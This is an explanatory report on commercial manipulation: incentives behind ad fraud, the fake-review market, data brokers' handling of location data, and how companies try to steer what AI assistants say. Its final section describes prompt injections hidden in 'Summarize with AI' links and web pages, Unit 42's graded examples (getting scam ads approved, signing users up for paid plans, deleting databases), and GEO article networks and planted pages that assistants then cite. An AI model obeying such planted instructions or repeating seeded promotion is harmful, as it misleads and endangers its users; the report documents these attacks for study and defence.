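The history suggests that intermediaries paid by volume have weak incentives to detect cheating. Imagine an SSP that handles $100 million of ads for a 12% fee, close to the ANA's figures, and suppose that 5% of the spending goes to fake traffic. Removing that traffic would cost the SSP $600,000 a year in fees, plus the expense of finding it. To break even, the SSP would have to keep more than $5 million of spending that it would otherwise have lost, and advertisers leave only if they notice the problem. The SSP would lose less if advertisers spent the recovered money on real ads through it. Fou doubts that they could, because real people don't visit enough pages to absorb the largest advertisers' budgets.

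Intermediaries have sometimes acted against fraud, though. The prosecutors thanked Google and MediaMath, which ran a DSP, for helping to take down 3ve, and the industry created ads.txt. Both efforts targeted impostors who took money from the legitimate ad trade. Mislabelled reseller accounts, which bring money into the trade, persisted even though the evidence was in public files. This is roughly what one would expect if intermediaries respond more to their own losses than to their customers'.

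Payment by volume may also be too narrow an explanation. Uber paid for first trips, and the networks found a way to cheat on those. Frisch warned marketers that neither their agency nor their own staff would look for fraud, even though employees don't earn a commission on fake clicks. Fou's explanation is that a marketer who has reported a successful campaign does not want to tell the boss that most of the money was wasted.

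An AI developer may have a stronger reason than an ad exchange to look for manipulation. If its assistant keeps recommending bad chairs, users may switch to a rival, although advertising inside chatbots could mean the developer has to please advertisers too. Users would also have to notice that the recommendations were bad, and someone who buys one chair has much less information than Uber, which had an analytics team and records of its installs but started investigating only after complaints about Breitbart.

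## What do fake reviews show?

Someone buying a single chair can at least read earlier buyers' reviews. Online reviews are like the forum posts that promoters now aim at AI assistants, because almost anyone can write one and readers trust it only if they think the writer has nothing to sell. Three groups of researchers have studied which businesses fake their reviews, and one also measured what the businesses gained.

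### How a seller buys a review

The cheapest way for sellers to get fake reviews is to write them themselves. In 2004, an error on Amazon's Canadian site revealed the names of its book reviewers, some of whom were the books' authors and publishers. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) describes this episode and mentions freelancers who offered to write a good or bad hotel review for $5.

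Amazon labels a review as verified if the reviewer bought the product there, so sellers who want the label have to arrange a purchase. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, sent research assistants into the private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers. A typical deal works like this:

1. The seller posts a photo of the product, and a member of the group replies by private message.
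2. To avoid detection by Amazon, the seller sends search keywords instead of a link.
3. The member finds the product, pays the full price, waits about ten days and posts a five-star review, preferably a long one with photos.
4. The seller refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products the seller added a cash payment, which averaged $6.24.

Between March and October 2020, He and colleagues found about 23 such groups on an average day. Each received 568 requests for reviews a day and had around 16,000 members, though many people belonged to several groups. Facebook periodically deleted the groups, and new ones quickly replaced them.

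The refund makes these reviews fairly expensive. Let $\lambda$ be the seller's gross margin as a share of the price, $c$ Amazon's commission, $\tau$ the sales tax and $f$ the PayPal fee. If the seller adds no cash payment, the number of extra sales that pays for one fake review is

$$Q = \frac{1-\lambda+\tau+f+c}{\lambda-c}.$$

For a $25 humidifier that costs $15 to make, one fake review costs the seller about $19.40, using the tax and fees in He and colleagues' work. Each extra sale earns $8 after an 8% commission, so the seller breaks even at 2.4 extra sales per review. If the same humidifier cost $20 to make, the seller would need 8.1 extra sales. Fake reviews therefore suit cheaply made products with wide margins. This calculation leaves out the risk of punishment.

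### What the reviews did for sales

Sherry He and colleagues followed about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020. After recruitment began, new reviews per week nearly doubled, and the average weekly rating rose by about a tenth of a star for two weeks. Sales of the average product rose from about 16 units a week to 20. But sellers tended to cut prices and buy more advertising at the same time, and the paid reviewers' own purchases counted as sales.

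An unusually large purge of reviews by Amazon in mid-March 2020 helped to separate these causes. The sellers of 74 products had started recruiting around then and got little or no increase in reviews. He and colleagues compared these products with others whose sellers had recruited at different times, after matching them on age, ratings and number of reviews. They used Amazon's sales rank, in which the best-selling product is number 1. The rank number of the unlucky products rose by about 22%, while that of the others fell by about 16%. Fake reviews therefore left a product's rank number about 31% lower than it would have been. (The paper's figure of 45.5% is the same gap measured from the lower number.)

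After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, sales declined and ratings fell below where they had been before the campaign. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruitment began, He and colleagues found that more than a fifth of the new ratings two months after it ended were one star. This contradicts some economists' suggestion that good new products might use fake reviews to get noticed and then keep their ratings honestly.

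### Which businesses cheat

Mayzlin and colleagues compared the ratings of 2,931 hotels in mid-sized US cities on TripAdvisor and Expedia, without trying to identify individual fake reviews. In 2011, anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night there through its site in the previous six months. Because the two sites might attract different travellers, a gap in ratings alone would prove little. They therefore tested whether the gap was wider for hotels that had more reason to fake reviews.

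The researchers expected small owners to post more fake reviews. A fake review helps only the hotel it praises, but if TripAdvisor caught a company that owns 41 hotels, it could punish all of them. After an executive at one hotel in an Irish group solicited good reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel's page and removed reviews from the pages of other hotels in the group.

The average hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews, of which 37 gave five stars and 30 gave one or two. Mayzlin and colleagues estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake five-star reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel within half a kilometre of such an independent hotel had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated one.

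The evidence that hotels post fake negative reviews of rivals is stronger than the evidence that they post fake positive reviews of themselves. TripAdvisor's users may give small independent hotels more five-star reviews because they like those hotels more than Expedia's users do, and the estimates for five-star reviews roughly halved when Mayzlin and colleagues accounted for other features of the hotels. A difference in taste seems less likely to explain the negative reviews, because TripAdvisor's users have no obvious reason to dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door.

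Luca and Zervas (2016) used the reviews that Yelp's filter removed as a proxy for fakes. According to He and colleagues' summary, these reviews were more common for restaurants that had low ratings, were independent or had more close competitors. This method depends on the filter's accuracy. If the filter wrongly removed honest reviews more often for little-known restaurants, those restaurants would look more dishonest than they were.

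Almost none of the sellers who bought reviews on Amazon were well-known brands, and the typical one offered about eight products. Bad ratings do not explain the cheating, because these sellers' products averaged 4.4 stars when He and colleagues first saw them recruiting reviewers, compared with 4.2 for competing products. However, earlier campaigns may have inflated the 4.4.

He and colleagues also thought attacks on rivals were unlikely on Amazon, because the attacker would have to pay full price for the rival's product, and the customers the rival lost might go to any of dozens of other sellers. On TripAdvisor, an attack cost almost nothing, and a hotel that attacked its neighbor had a good chance of getting the guests the neighbor lost.

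These studies cannot show that ordinary businesses outnumber professional criminals, because none of them counts the criminals. But criminals working for themselves would have little reason to target hotels with independent neighbours. The professionals who do appear, such as the $5 freelancers, are selling a service to businesses.

### The competitive trap

Suppose that two sellers, A and B, offer the same $25 humidifier, which costs each of them $15 to make. Each sells 100 a month and earns $8 a sale, or $800. Ten fake reviews cost about $194. Suppose also that a seller who buys them takes 40 sales from the other, unless the other buys reviews too. Each cell gives A's monthly profit and then B's.

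| | B stays honest | B buys reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays honest** | $800, $800 | $480, $926 |
| **A buys reviews** | $926, $480 | $606, $606 |

Whatever B does, A earns $126 more by buying reviews, and the same is true for B. If both buy, each goes back to selling 100 and has wasted $194. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises only if the reviews bring each seller at least 25 extra sales, because with fewer, a seller would earn more by staying honest.

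Buyers' suspicion can make honesty still more costly. In a model by Mayzlin and colleagues, the quality that hotel A appears to have is

$$\hat q_A = q_A + e_{A,A} - e_{B,A},$$

where $q_A$ is its true quality, $e_{A,A}$ is the fake praise it gives itself and $e_{B,A}$ is the harm from its rival's attacks. Buyers cannot pick out the fakes, but they know how much faking to expect and correct for it. Leave attacks aside, and suppose that a hotel deserves 4.0 stars and buyers expect it to add 0.3. If it cheats as expected, its page shows 4.3 and buyers correctly take it for a 4.0 hotel. If it stays honest, its page shows 4.0 and buyers take it for 3.7.

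A penalty could stop both sellers from buying reviews. In the humidifier example, neither would buy them if the expected fine were more than $126. US law allows a fine of up to $53,088 for one violation, so a one-in-400 chance of having to pay the maximum would be enough.

### Filters and fines

Amazon removed many of the fake reviews, but slowly. It eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on the products that He and colleagues followed, on average more than 100 days after they were posted, while the median campaign to recruit reviewers lasted six days. The products stayed higher in search results for at least two months after recruitment ended. The researchers suggest that Amazon could use its search ranking to penalize sellers who recruit fake reviewers.

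Requiring reviewers to make a purchase only partly solves the problem. Mayzlin and colleagues conclude that this requirement limited fake reviews on Expedia, but the average hotel there had only about a third as many reviews as on TripAdvisor. On Amazon, 98% of the deleted reviews came from verified purchases, because the sellers had refunded the buyers.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sued over fake reviews before, but a rule that took effect in October 2024 lets it go straight to federal court and seek fines. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists six banned practices:

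- creating, buying or selling fake reviews;
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, or negative;
- posting reviews by insiders who hide their connection to the business;
- passing off a company's own site as an independent review site;
- suppressing bad reviews;
- buying or selling fake followers, likes and similar signs of popularity.

Enforcement started slowly. In December 2025, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) counted one case that alleged a breach of the rule. The case was against the company Growth Cave, over testimonials from people who had not disclosed that they worked for it. The FTC also sent warning letters that month to ten companies it did not name.

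Two larger cases followed in spring 2026. The FTC alleged that employees of TruHeight, which sold supplements meant to make children taller, had written several thousand five-star reviews on its website. TruHeight settled, and the final order bars it from using fake reviews. In May, the federal government and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which they say posed as thousands of local repair businesses. The Department of Justice is seeking fines and compensation for customers. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General sues Illinois-based home services broker for deceiving homeowners* (2026), says that a reviewer named "Lance Smith" gave dozens of five-star reviews to electrical contractors.

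By mid-May 2026, the FTC had alleged breaches of the rule in three cases. In 2020, the Facebook groups were receiving about 13,000 requests for reviews a day, though many may have been duplicates. Sellers abroad may also be hard to fine, and 84% of the Amazon sellers whom He and colleagues could trace through US trademark records were in China. A small hotel with seven fake reviews probably faces a risk much lower than one in 400.

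The UK has put more responsibility on websites. The consumer provisions of its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which took effect in April 2025, ban fake reviews and require businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. A review platform that profits from extra traffic therefore has a reason to look for fakes even if its users never notice them.

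### Reviews written by AI

The FTC's rule covers fake reviews written by AI, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). The FTC has been less consistent about the tools that generate them. In 2024 it banned Rytr, an AI writing assistant, from offering a service that generated reviews. It reversed the order in December 2025, concluding that the order unduly burdened AI innovation, Mondaq reports.

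AI probably makes the most difference on sites that let anyone post reviews. Mayzlin and colleagues assume that each additional fake is harder to produce than the last, because an owner can write the first review naturally but has to make the thirtieth unlike the other twenty-nine. A language model can write thirty different reviews in moments. AI saves an Amazon seller much less, because most of the $19.40 pays for the humidifier and a review gets the verified label only through a real purchase.

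AI also weakens filters that look for telltale wording. In an experiment that Mayzlin and colleagues describe, Ott and colleagues (2011) paid people to invent hotel reviews and found that genuine reviews were more specific about the hotel's layout. A hotel owner could easily give such details to an AI model. Mayzlin and colleagues suggest that filters also consider who owns a hotel and its neighbours, since these facts are very hard to change. Detecting AI writing would not show whether a review is fake, because an honest guest may use AI to tidy up a review and a paid reviewer may write without it.

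### Are the reviews still useful?

Fake reviews may do limited damage to a rating that many honest customers contribute to. Seven five-star reviews among 120 would lift an average TripAdvisor hotel from about 3.43 stars to 3.52. Hotels' ratings vary far more than that, with a standard deviation of 0.75, so a traveller could still tell most good hotels from bad ones. But seven is only the estimated difference in fake reviews between two kinds of hotel, so the total number of fakes could be higher.

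Readers also seem to make some allowance for cheating. In an earlier study of online bookshops, Chevalier and Mayzlin found that bad reviews affected sales more than good ones did, perhaps because buyers suspected that more of the good ones were fake. Honest customers eventually corrected the inflated ratings on Amazon by leaving one-star reviews.

That correction came too late for the people who complained, because they had already bought the bad product. General suspicion is also a crude defence when only some sellers cheat and buyers cannot tell which. If buyers subtract a tenth of a star from every rating, they still overrate a seller who added two tenths, and they underrate one who added nothing.

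## What does data brokerage show?

*Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026), an announcement by California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, defines a data broker as a business that gathers and sells information that consumers did not give it directly. Other companies are willing to sell brokers the data they want, so brokers seldom need to steal it. Personal data is sold in private, so neither the people it describes nor most of its buyers can check it the way anyone can check a hotel's reviews, by comparing two websites.

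### How a broker builds a profile

In December 2012, the FTC ordered nine data brokers to hand over information about their business. FTC (2014) found that the brokers collected data on purchases, warranty registrations, magazine subscriptions and social media activity, largely without people's knowledge. One broker had 700 billion pieces of data, and another added more than 3 billion a month. Seven of the nine had shared data with another broker in the study, so a record could pass through several companies before anyone used it.

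Brokers then match the records to people. A shop may have a customer's email address, while a phone app has only the phone's advertising ID, a code that the operating system assigns so that marketers can recognize the phone. Some brokers sell data that links the two.

Data brokers also guess at what they don't know. One broker marked some people as "Inferred Married" because other facts about them suggested a spouse. Buyers can get a list of names or an audience segment, which is a group of people who supposedly share a trait. The FTC noted that a motorcycle dealer could use a segment called "Biker Enthusiasts" to offer discounts, while an insurer could use it as a sign of risky behaviour.

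### From a shopping app to the government

The FTC's *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc. and Venntel, Inc.*, a complaint against a location broker and its subsidiary, describes how location data travels. The steps below come from different parts of the complaint, so they show a possible route rather than the history of an actual record.

1. Someone installs an app that gives cash back on shopping. Its consent screen begins "Let's get you some cash" and asks for the phone's location in order to show nearby offers. It does not mention data brokers.
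2. The app records the phone's position to within about a metre, along with the time and the advertising ID.
3. A data supplier obtains the record and sells it to Gravy Analytics, sometimes through a second supplier. Gravy claimed to handle over 17 billion of these signals a day from about a billion phones, or 17 for each phone.
4. Gravy compares the position with outlines of buildings that its staff have drawn. If the phone was at a birthing class, Gravy can add its ID to "New Parents/Expecting", one of more than 1,100 segments it offers to businesses.
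5. Gravy also passes location data to Venntel, which sells it to public-sector customers. They can use Venntel's tools to follow a single phone continuously.

Those customers included US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to the *Gravy Analytics* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, which cites records from a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union. A person who wanted a discount could therefore end up in an immigration agency's data.

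Brokers also get data from the automated auctions for online ads. Every bidder, including those that lose, receives a bid request that can include a phone's advertising ID and location. The FTC's *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc* alleges that the broker Mobilewalla kept this information even when it lost, although the exchanges' terms prohibited that. Mobilewalla collected more than 2 billion advertising IDs between January 2018 and June 2020, and it estimated that about 60% of its consumer data in that period came from auctions. It used location data to help one client poach nurses from competing health centres, and it tried to track where union organizers travelled.

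### Fifty thousand military records

In *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (2023), Sherman, Barton and colleagues at Duke University tested how easily a stranger could buy sensitive data. They contacted 12 US brokers and bought from three. Using a US web domain, they bought 34,951 records for $6,931.69. They then posed as a buyer in Asia, with a .asia domain and a Singaporean internet address, and bought another 15,048 for $3,362.

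All the records had names and contact details, and some included religion, net worth and the ages of children. For $3,250, one broker sold them a list of 15,000 military personnel with checkboxes for 15 health conditions. Another broker sent a price list for basic contact details, from which these totals follow:

| Records | Price per record | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | $0.20 | $500 |
| 10,000 | $0.10 | $1,000 |
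| 100,000 | $0.06 | $6,000 |
| 250,000 | $0.04 | $10,000 |
| 500,000 | $0.02 | $10,000 |
| 1,500,000 | $0.01 | $15,000 |

A buyer would pay the same for 500,000 records as for 250,000. Copying a file costs the broker almost nothing, so the broker has a strong incentive to encourage large orders. After hearing that the researchers did not plan to contact anyone, one salesperson suggested they take 100,000 records at once.

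The same broker had said it needed to verify the researchers' identity, but dropped this requirement when they paid by wire transfer. Some brokers were more careful. Two refused to sell because the buyer had no website and was not a verified company, and a third would not provide location data around military sites. One of the three sellers refused to supply health data on the armed forces, but the researchers could buy it from another. One broker's caution does little to protect people if a competitor sells the same information.

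The purchases are weaker evidence about foreign spies than they may seem. Sherman and colleagues gave Duke's address for billing and sent their wire transfers through the university. This may have reassured the brokers, although only one asked about the address.

### Do buyers get what they pay for?

Some of the military data looks wrong. In one file of 4,951 people, 51% were women, compared with about 17% of the armed forces. Sherman and colleagues suggest that the broker may have collected data from an unrepresentative group. That would not explain a record in another file that listed two children in one field and three in others, though they say such entries may be approximations. In the health file, one person had all 15 conditions, including Alzheimer's, osteoporosis and emphysema, which looks like an error. The broker that sold this file promised at least 90% accuracy but seems to have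 checked only the email addresses.

*How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) is the main test of brokers' accuracy. It examined more than 90 audience segments from 19 brokers. Advertisers buy these segments without seeing how the broker made them. The brokers identified gender correctly only 42% of the time on average, ranging from 26% to 63%, according to a summary of the study in Nonagon's *How bad can digital targeting get*. In another of the study's tests, reported in *Frontier Papers*, a set of online research notes, 24.4% of the people selected were in the target group, while random selection would have achieved 26.5%.

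Whether such data is worth buying depends on its price as well as its accuracy. Suppose that a thousand ads cost $m$ and the data adds a fee of $d$. If a share $b$ of viewers would belong to the target group by chance, and the data raises that share to $a$, the cost of reaching each intended viewer falls only if

$$\frac{a}{b} > 1 + \frac{d}{m}.$$

With the figures of 24.4% and 26.5%, the left side of the inequality is 0.92, so an advertiser would lose by using the data even if it were free. But Nonagon reports that some ad-buying platforms more than doubled the accuracy of targeting by age and gender, while costs rose by about half. Those purchases satisfy the inequality, since 2 is greater than 1.5.

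Buyers don't seem to have forced brokers to improve. Neumann told The Record that the profiles many brokers sold in 2024 were no better than those he had measured eight years earlier. An advertiser who sees only total sales would have trouble telling whether poor sales came from a bad segment or a dull advertisement.

A broker with precise location data still has to guess what a visit means. Gravy could label people "Stay-at-Home Parents" if their phones appeared at toy stores and children's events. A working grandmother buying a birthday present might get the same label.

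### Who checked for consent?

Gravy knew it needed people's consent to use their location, according to the FTC's complaint. It asked suppliers for examples of the notices they showed to users, but kept using a supplier's data even if the supplier refused. One supplier said that people had agreed to share their data with "named 3rd-parties". Gravy knew it was not named but used the data anyway. Venntel had no procedure of its own for checking whether people had consented to government use of their data, and relied on Gravy.

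The FTC made similar allegations against Mobilewalla. It alleged that some suppliers collected data from thousands of apps, but Mobilewalla typically checked the notices in only three to five of them, and only once. If a tenth of a supplier's apps gave no proper notice, a random check of five would find none of them 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). According to the FTC, when a prospective client pointed out that one app did not name Mobilewalla as a recipient, a Mobilewalla employee wrote that if the client wanted specific consents from Americans, "This deal is dead." Mobilewalla lost the client but kept using the app's data.

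Both companies settled, so the FTC never had to prove these claims at trial. FTC (2025) announced a final order that prohibits Gravy and Venntel from selling sensitive location data, such as visits to clinics and places of worship. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that the proposed order made limited exceptions for national security and law enforcement. Mobilewalla's order also bars it from collecting auction data for any purpose other than taking part in the auctions. The FTC had never before alleged that collecting the data for other purposes was unfair.

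### How the law followed

The FTC sued another location broker, Kochava, in 2022 and took almost four years to settle the case. A judge dismissed it in May 2023 because the FTC had not alleged a "significant risk" of concrete harm, according to White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data*. IAPP's *A view from DC* adds that the judge thought the harm less severe because people could generally get the same information by other lawful means. If this excused a seller, every broker with the same data could defend itself by showing that the others sell it too.

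The FTC revised its complaint to stress how much Kochava knew about each person, and in February 2024 the judge let the case proceed. He accepted that an invasion of privacy can itself be an injury, and that the FTC needed to show only that harm was likely. Willkie (2026) reports that the two sides proposed a settlement in May 2026, in which Kochava neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Under its terms, Kochava may sell sensitive location data only if the person has expressly consented and the data is needed for a service the person requested.

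In *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, three former federal officials argue that these terms are weaker than those in a 2024 order against the broker X-Mode Social. Kochava itself may still use sensitive location data, for example to decide which ads someone sees, and the order does not explicitly forbid keeping data forever.

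In December 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed a general federal rule that would have treated many data brokers like credit bureaus and limited the sale of people's information for purposes such as marketing. The CFPB withdrew the proposal in May 2025. Orrick's *CFPB withdraws its proposed rule on data brokers* (2025) explains that the CFPB considered the rule unnecessary at the time because of new agency policies, and that commenters had questioned the agency's legal authority.

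In 2014 the FTC asked Congress to create a central website where people could find data brokers and opt out. California went further with its Delete Act, signed in October 2023. In January 2026 the state opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which sends a person's single deletion request to every registered broker.

Brokers have had to process these requests since 1 August 2026. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that the platform turns personal details into hashes, strings of characters that hide the original details. Brokers download the hashes, look for matches in their own records and have 45 days to delete what they find. If a broker knows someone only by an old email address that the person left off the form, the broker may find no match and keep the record.

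More than 500,000 Californians had signed up by late August, according to MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026). That is a little over 1% of the state's population. More than 600 brokers had registered by July, but brokers that fail to register do not receive the deletion requests. Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP is now live* lists failure to register among the regulator's main targets so far. Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026) reports that CalPrivacy also plans to review how brokers handled requests in the first 90 days, which ended in late October. Independent audits of brokers do not begin until 2028.

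### Harm without a break-in

Data brokerage shows that ordinary trade can do serious harm even when nobody steals anything and each sale looks minor. The FTC's complaints describe a group that used phone location data to identify a Catholic priest who had visited places associated with gay people. He had to resign. One location signal would have revealed little, but signals reveal more as they accumulate. The data broker Venntel told customers that it had tracked one phone for 90 days and identified where the phone's owner slept and worked.

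Not all of this can fairly be called lawful. Mobilewalla broke the auction exchanges' terms, and Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, concluded that selling precise, identifiable location data without informed consent is already illegal under the FTC's general powers. But the Duke researchers bought their records openly, and the location brokers operated for years before the FTC acted. The trade also has benefits, including fraud prevention, and the complaints include no count of the people it has harmed.

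The comparison with AI integrity has a more basic limit, because selling someone's true location violates confidentiality rather than integrity. The record can pass from the app to Venntel unchanged. Brokers also sell plenty of false information, but mostly because they guess carelessly, and they gain nothing by making a particular person look married. A chair maker that plants forum posts, by contrast, wants to push the assistant's answer in a particular direction. Location signals also build on each other, which rival companies' promotions may not do.

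The closer parallel is how companies handled provenance, the record of where data came from. Every company between the app and Venntel's customers could treat checking it as somebody else's job, and the final buyer had little means to check. An AI developer that buys training data through a similar chain of vendors would have just as much trouble finding out who wrote a biased example or who paid for it.

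## How do companies influence what AI assistants say?

A company that wants an AI assistant to repeat its claims usually has to put them somewhere the assistant can read them, often on a public web page. Researchers can therefore look for such material, and several groups did so in 2026. They found many attempts by ordinary businesses. It is harder to establish whether these attempts work. Results in experiments have ranged from no effect to a bad product appearing near the top of most answers.

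### Instructions hidden in links and pages

Microsoft found 50 different promotional requests from 31 companies in the links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The companies were in industries including health, finance and legal services, and one was a security vendor. Many just asked the assistant to remember them as a good source, but the most aggressive put a full sales pitch into its memory.

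Microsoft traced the buttons to free software whose makers advertised it as a "growth hack". Website plugins also let a marketing manager add a button without writing code or knowing that security researchers think doing so is an attack.

These figures are counts of attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the instruction, or whether any later recommendation changed. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

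The buttons could also help people other than the companies that install them. Microsoft noted that many of the websites had comment sections or forums. An assistant that has learned to trust a site might also trust a stranger's comment there.

Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Software picked out pages with phrases typical of prompt injection, Google's Gemini model classified the purpose of each passage, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles explaining what prompt injection is.

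Some of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden instructions for assistants to change their tone, and others were meant to add helpful context to AI summaries. One site owner tried to trap AI readers on a page that never finished loading. Other sites included instructions to promote their business over its rivals, and automated marketing software seemed to have written at least one of these. Google found few attempts to steal data, and none of the attacks it saw was very advanced.

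Google did not give the number of pages in each category, so the scan can't show whether businesses outnumber pranksters or thieves. Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, but that category excludes promotion. The archive also leaves out most social media, and a search for commands misses flattering articles that contain none. Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse*, a trade article on Google's post of 23 April 2026, told search marketers that text aimed at AI had become an attack surface.

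Criminals use the same techniques as marketers. In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* sorted the injections that the security company had detected by what their authors wanted:

| Severity | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Play, or protecting a website | Making an assistant write nonsense; keeping AI away from a page |
| Medium | A preferred answer, outside finance | Getting a job applicant rated highly; suppressing bad reviews of a business |
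| High | Direct financial gain | Promoting a phishing site; making an unauthorized purchase; getting a scam advertisement approved |
| Critical | Destruction or system-wide compromise | Deleting a database; leaking confidential information |

Unit 42 graded the injections by what they were meant to do, because it had little information about which ones succeeded. An injection from a chair maker that wants only good reviews in an AI summary would be graded medium. The high level includes clear fraud, such as a page that impersonated a betting site. It also includes a case closer to pushy selling, in which a website contained code meant to make an AI agent sign its user up for a paid plan.

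The most elaborate case was a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden injections meant to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this kind of attack fooling an AI ad reviewer in real use.

### Paid articles and forum posts

A company can also influence an assistant by supplying material for it to quote. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said that companies selling these products had been posting covertly so that AI search engines would pick up their claims (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). The moderators also blamed a surge of interest in peptides and the growing use of AI to write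 posts, so some of the unwanted material may have come from ordinary enthusiasts. The ban also prevents honest users from starting discussions on these subjects.

In China, the trade in generative engine optimization (GEO) became a national scandal. A consumer-rights broadcast in March 2026 showed GEO software that wrote articles about a smart wristband that did not exist. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) reports that some assistants then recommended the wristband. An obscure liquor brand also got into several assistants' top-ten lists after small websites published articles rating it above Moutai and Wuliangye, two of the country's most famous brands.

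Wang Dingtao, an official of a digital-culture industry alliance, told the newspaper how a GEO firm typically works. The client chooses the assistants it wants to appear in, and the firm lists relevant search terms. The firm then collects the client's publicity material, plans articles around the search terms and decides where to publish them. Finally, it questions the assistants again and considers the job more or less done if the brand now appears with the desired description. Wang said the customers are often small or new brands that cannot afford large advertising campaigns, much like the little-known sellers who bought reviews on Amazon.

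The trade continued after the broadcast. Three months later, Beijing Youth Daily found that the publicity had made GEO better known, and that firms had started describing their service as "source management" instead of promising to influence answers. China's internet regulator had meanwhile begun a campaign against the misuse of AI, including malicious GEO. Chinese law already requires advertisements to be identifiable, but Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor, told the newspaper that many people in the business did not think they were doing anything illegal.

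Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, mapped a network of accounts that publishes such articles. They began by paying a GEO vendor for two articles about a fictitious company, which revealed two of the accounts. They looked up the other brands that these accounts promoted, searched for more accounts that named the same brands, and repeated the process. They counted an account as part of the network if it promoted several clients, shared titles with another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. In a sample checked by hand, about 92% of the accounts that this rule had accepted belonged to the network.

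This produced 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms, with 466,357 articles that Tang and colleagues classified as paid promotion. The article count is an estimate, because they had direct proof of payment only for the articles they ordered. Only 11% of the others named an identified client in the title, and software classified the rest from their format, wording or the account's history. A human annotator agreed with the classification for 89% of a sample of 153 articles.

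The clients are the strongest evidence so far that ordinary companies are behind this kind of promotion. Of the articles for lesser-known brands, 96% promoted ordinary goods and services, mainly consumer products, health products and financial services. In earlier studies of Chinese search spam, ordinary commerce made up at most a fifth of the promoted content, and most of the rest promoted gambling, counterfeit goods and unlicensed pharmacies. But Tang and colleagues found the network by following one vendor's clients, and a vendor that serves casinos might have led them to a very different network.

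Many of the accounts posed as news outlets or experts, but the median account on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform that also hosts articles, had nine followers. Some readers may have found the articles through search engines, but their main audience was probably software. On the network's core Bilibili accounts, the share of articles written as ranked lists of products rose from 16% in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Such lists directly answer questions like "which chair is best?", with the client's product ranked first.

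Tang and colleagues then asked nine Chinese and American assistants the questions these articles were meant to answer. Of the cited pages they could retrieve, 4.5% came directly from an account in the network. The share rises to 20% if it includes copies on other websites and any page that mentions the client, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. Neither figure applies to assistants' answers in general, because the researchers chose subjects on which the network was active.

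Eight of the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of their answers, compared with 68% for leading brands in the same categories. Tang and colleagues present this as evidence that the promotion works. But they did not ask the same questions before the campaigns began, so some of the clients might have appeared anyway. The researchers acknowledge in describing their method that the comparison shows only an association.

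Their example of Baidu's assistant Wenxin is harder to dismiss. When they asked it to rank makers of road bikes, two of its three answers described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Since June 2024, the network had published 1,185 articles naming the "king". Of the 98 references behind Wenxin's answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. Cyclists may have invented the phrase, but Wenxin was clearly relying on pages that repeated it.

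### Does a planted page reach the answer?

AI assistants can quickly pick up a claim from a planted page if nobody else has written about the subject. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked its author first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Despite the title, the assistants almost certainly found the page by searching the web, since a day is too short to train and release a new model.

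In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test on ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and the Chinese assistant Doubao. They collected 17,211 citations to see which websites each service cited most. The share of citations that came from just 20 domains ranged from 20.5% to 70.8%, depending on the service. They also tested 22 publishing platforms connected to often-cited domains, and on 15 of them a newcomer could open an account and post without much difficulty.

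They then published articles about a concept they had made up. Eight of the ten services cited the articles within seven days, some after 24 hours and others after more than five days.

The choice of platform mattered more than the number of posts. In five comparisons between matched topics, articles on platforms that a service often cited appeared in its answers sooner than those on platforms it seldom cited. The best result on a seldom-cited platform took 20 posts. Articles on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week, even after 40 posts. A chair maker might therefore gain little from filling a new website with articles, though the trial was short and an established company's site could do better than a new blog.

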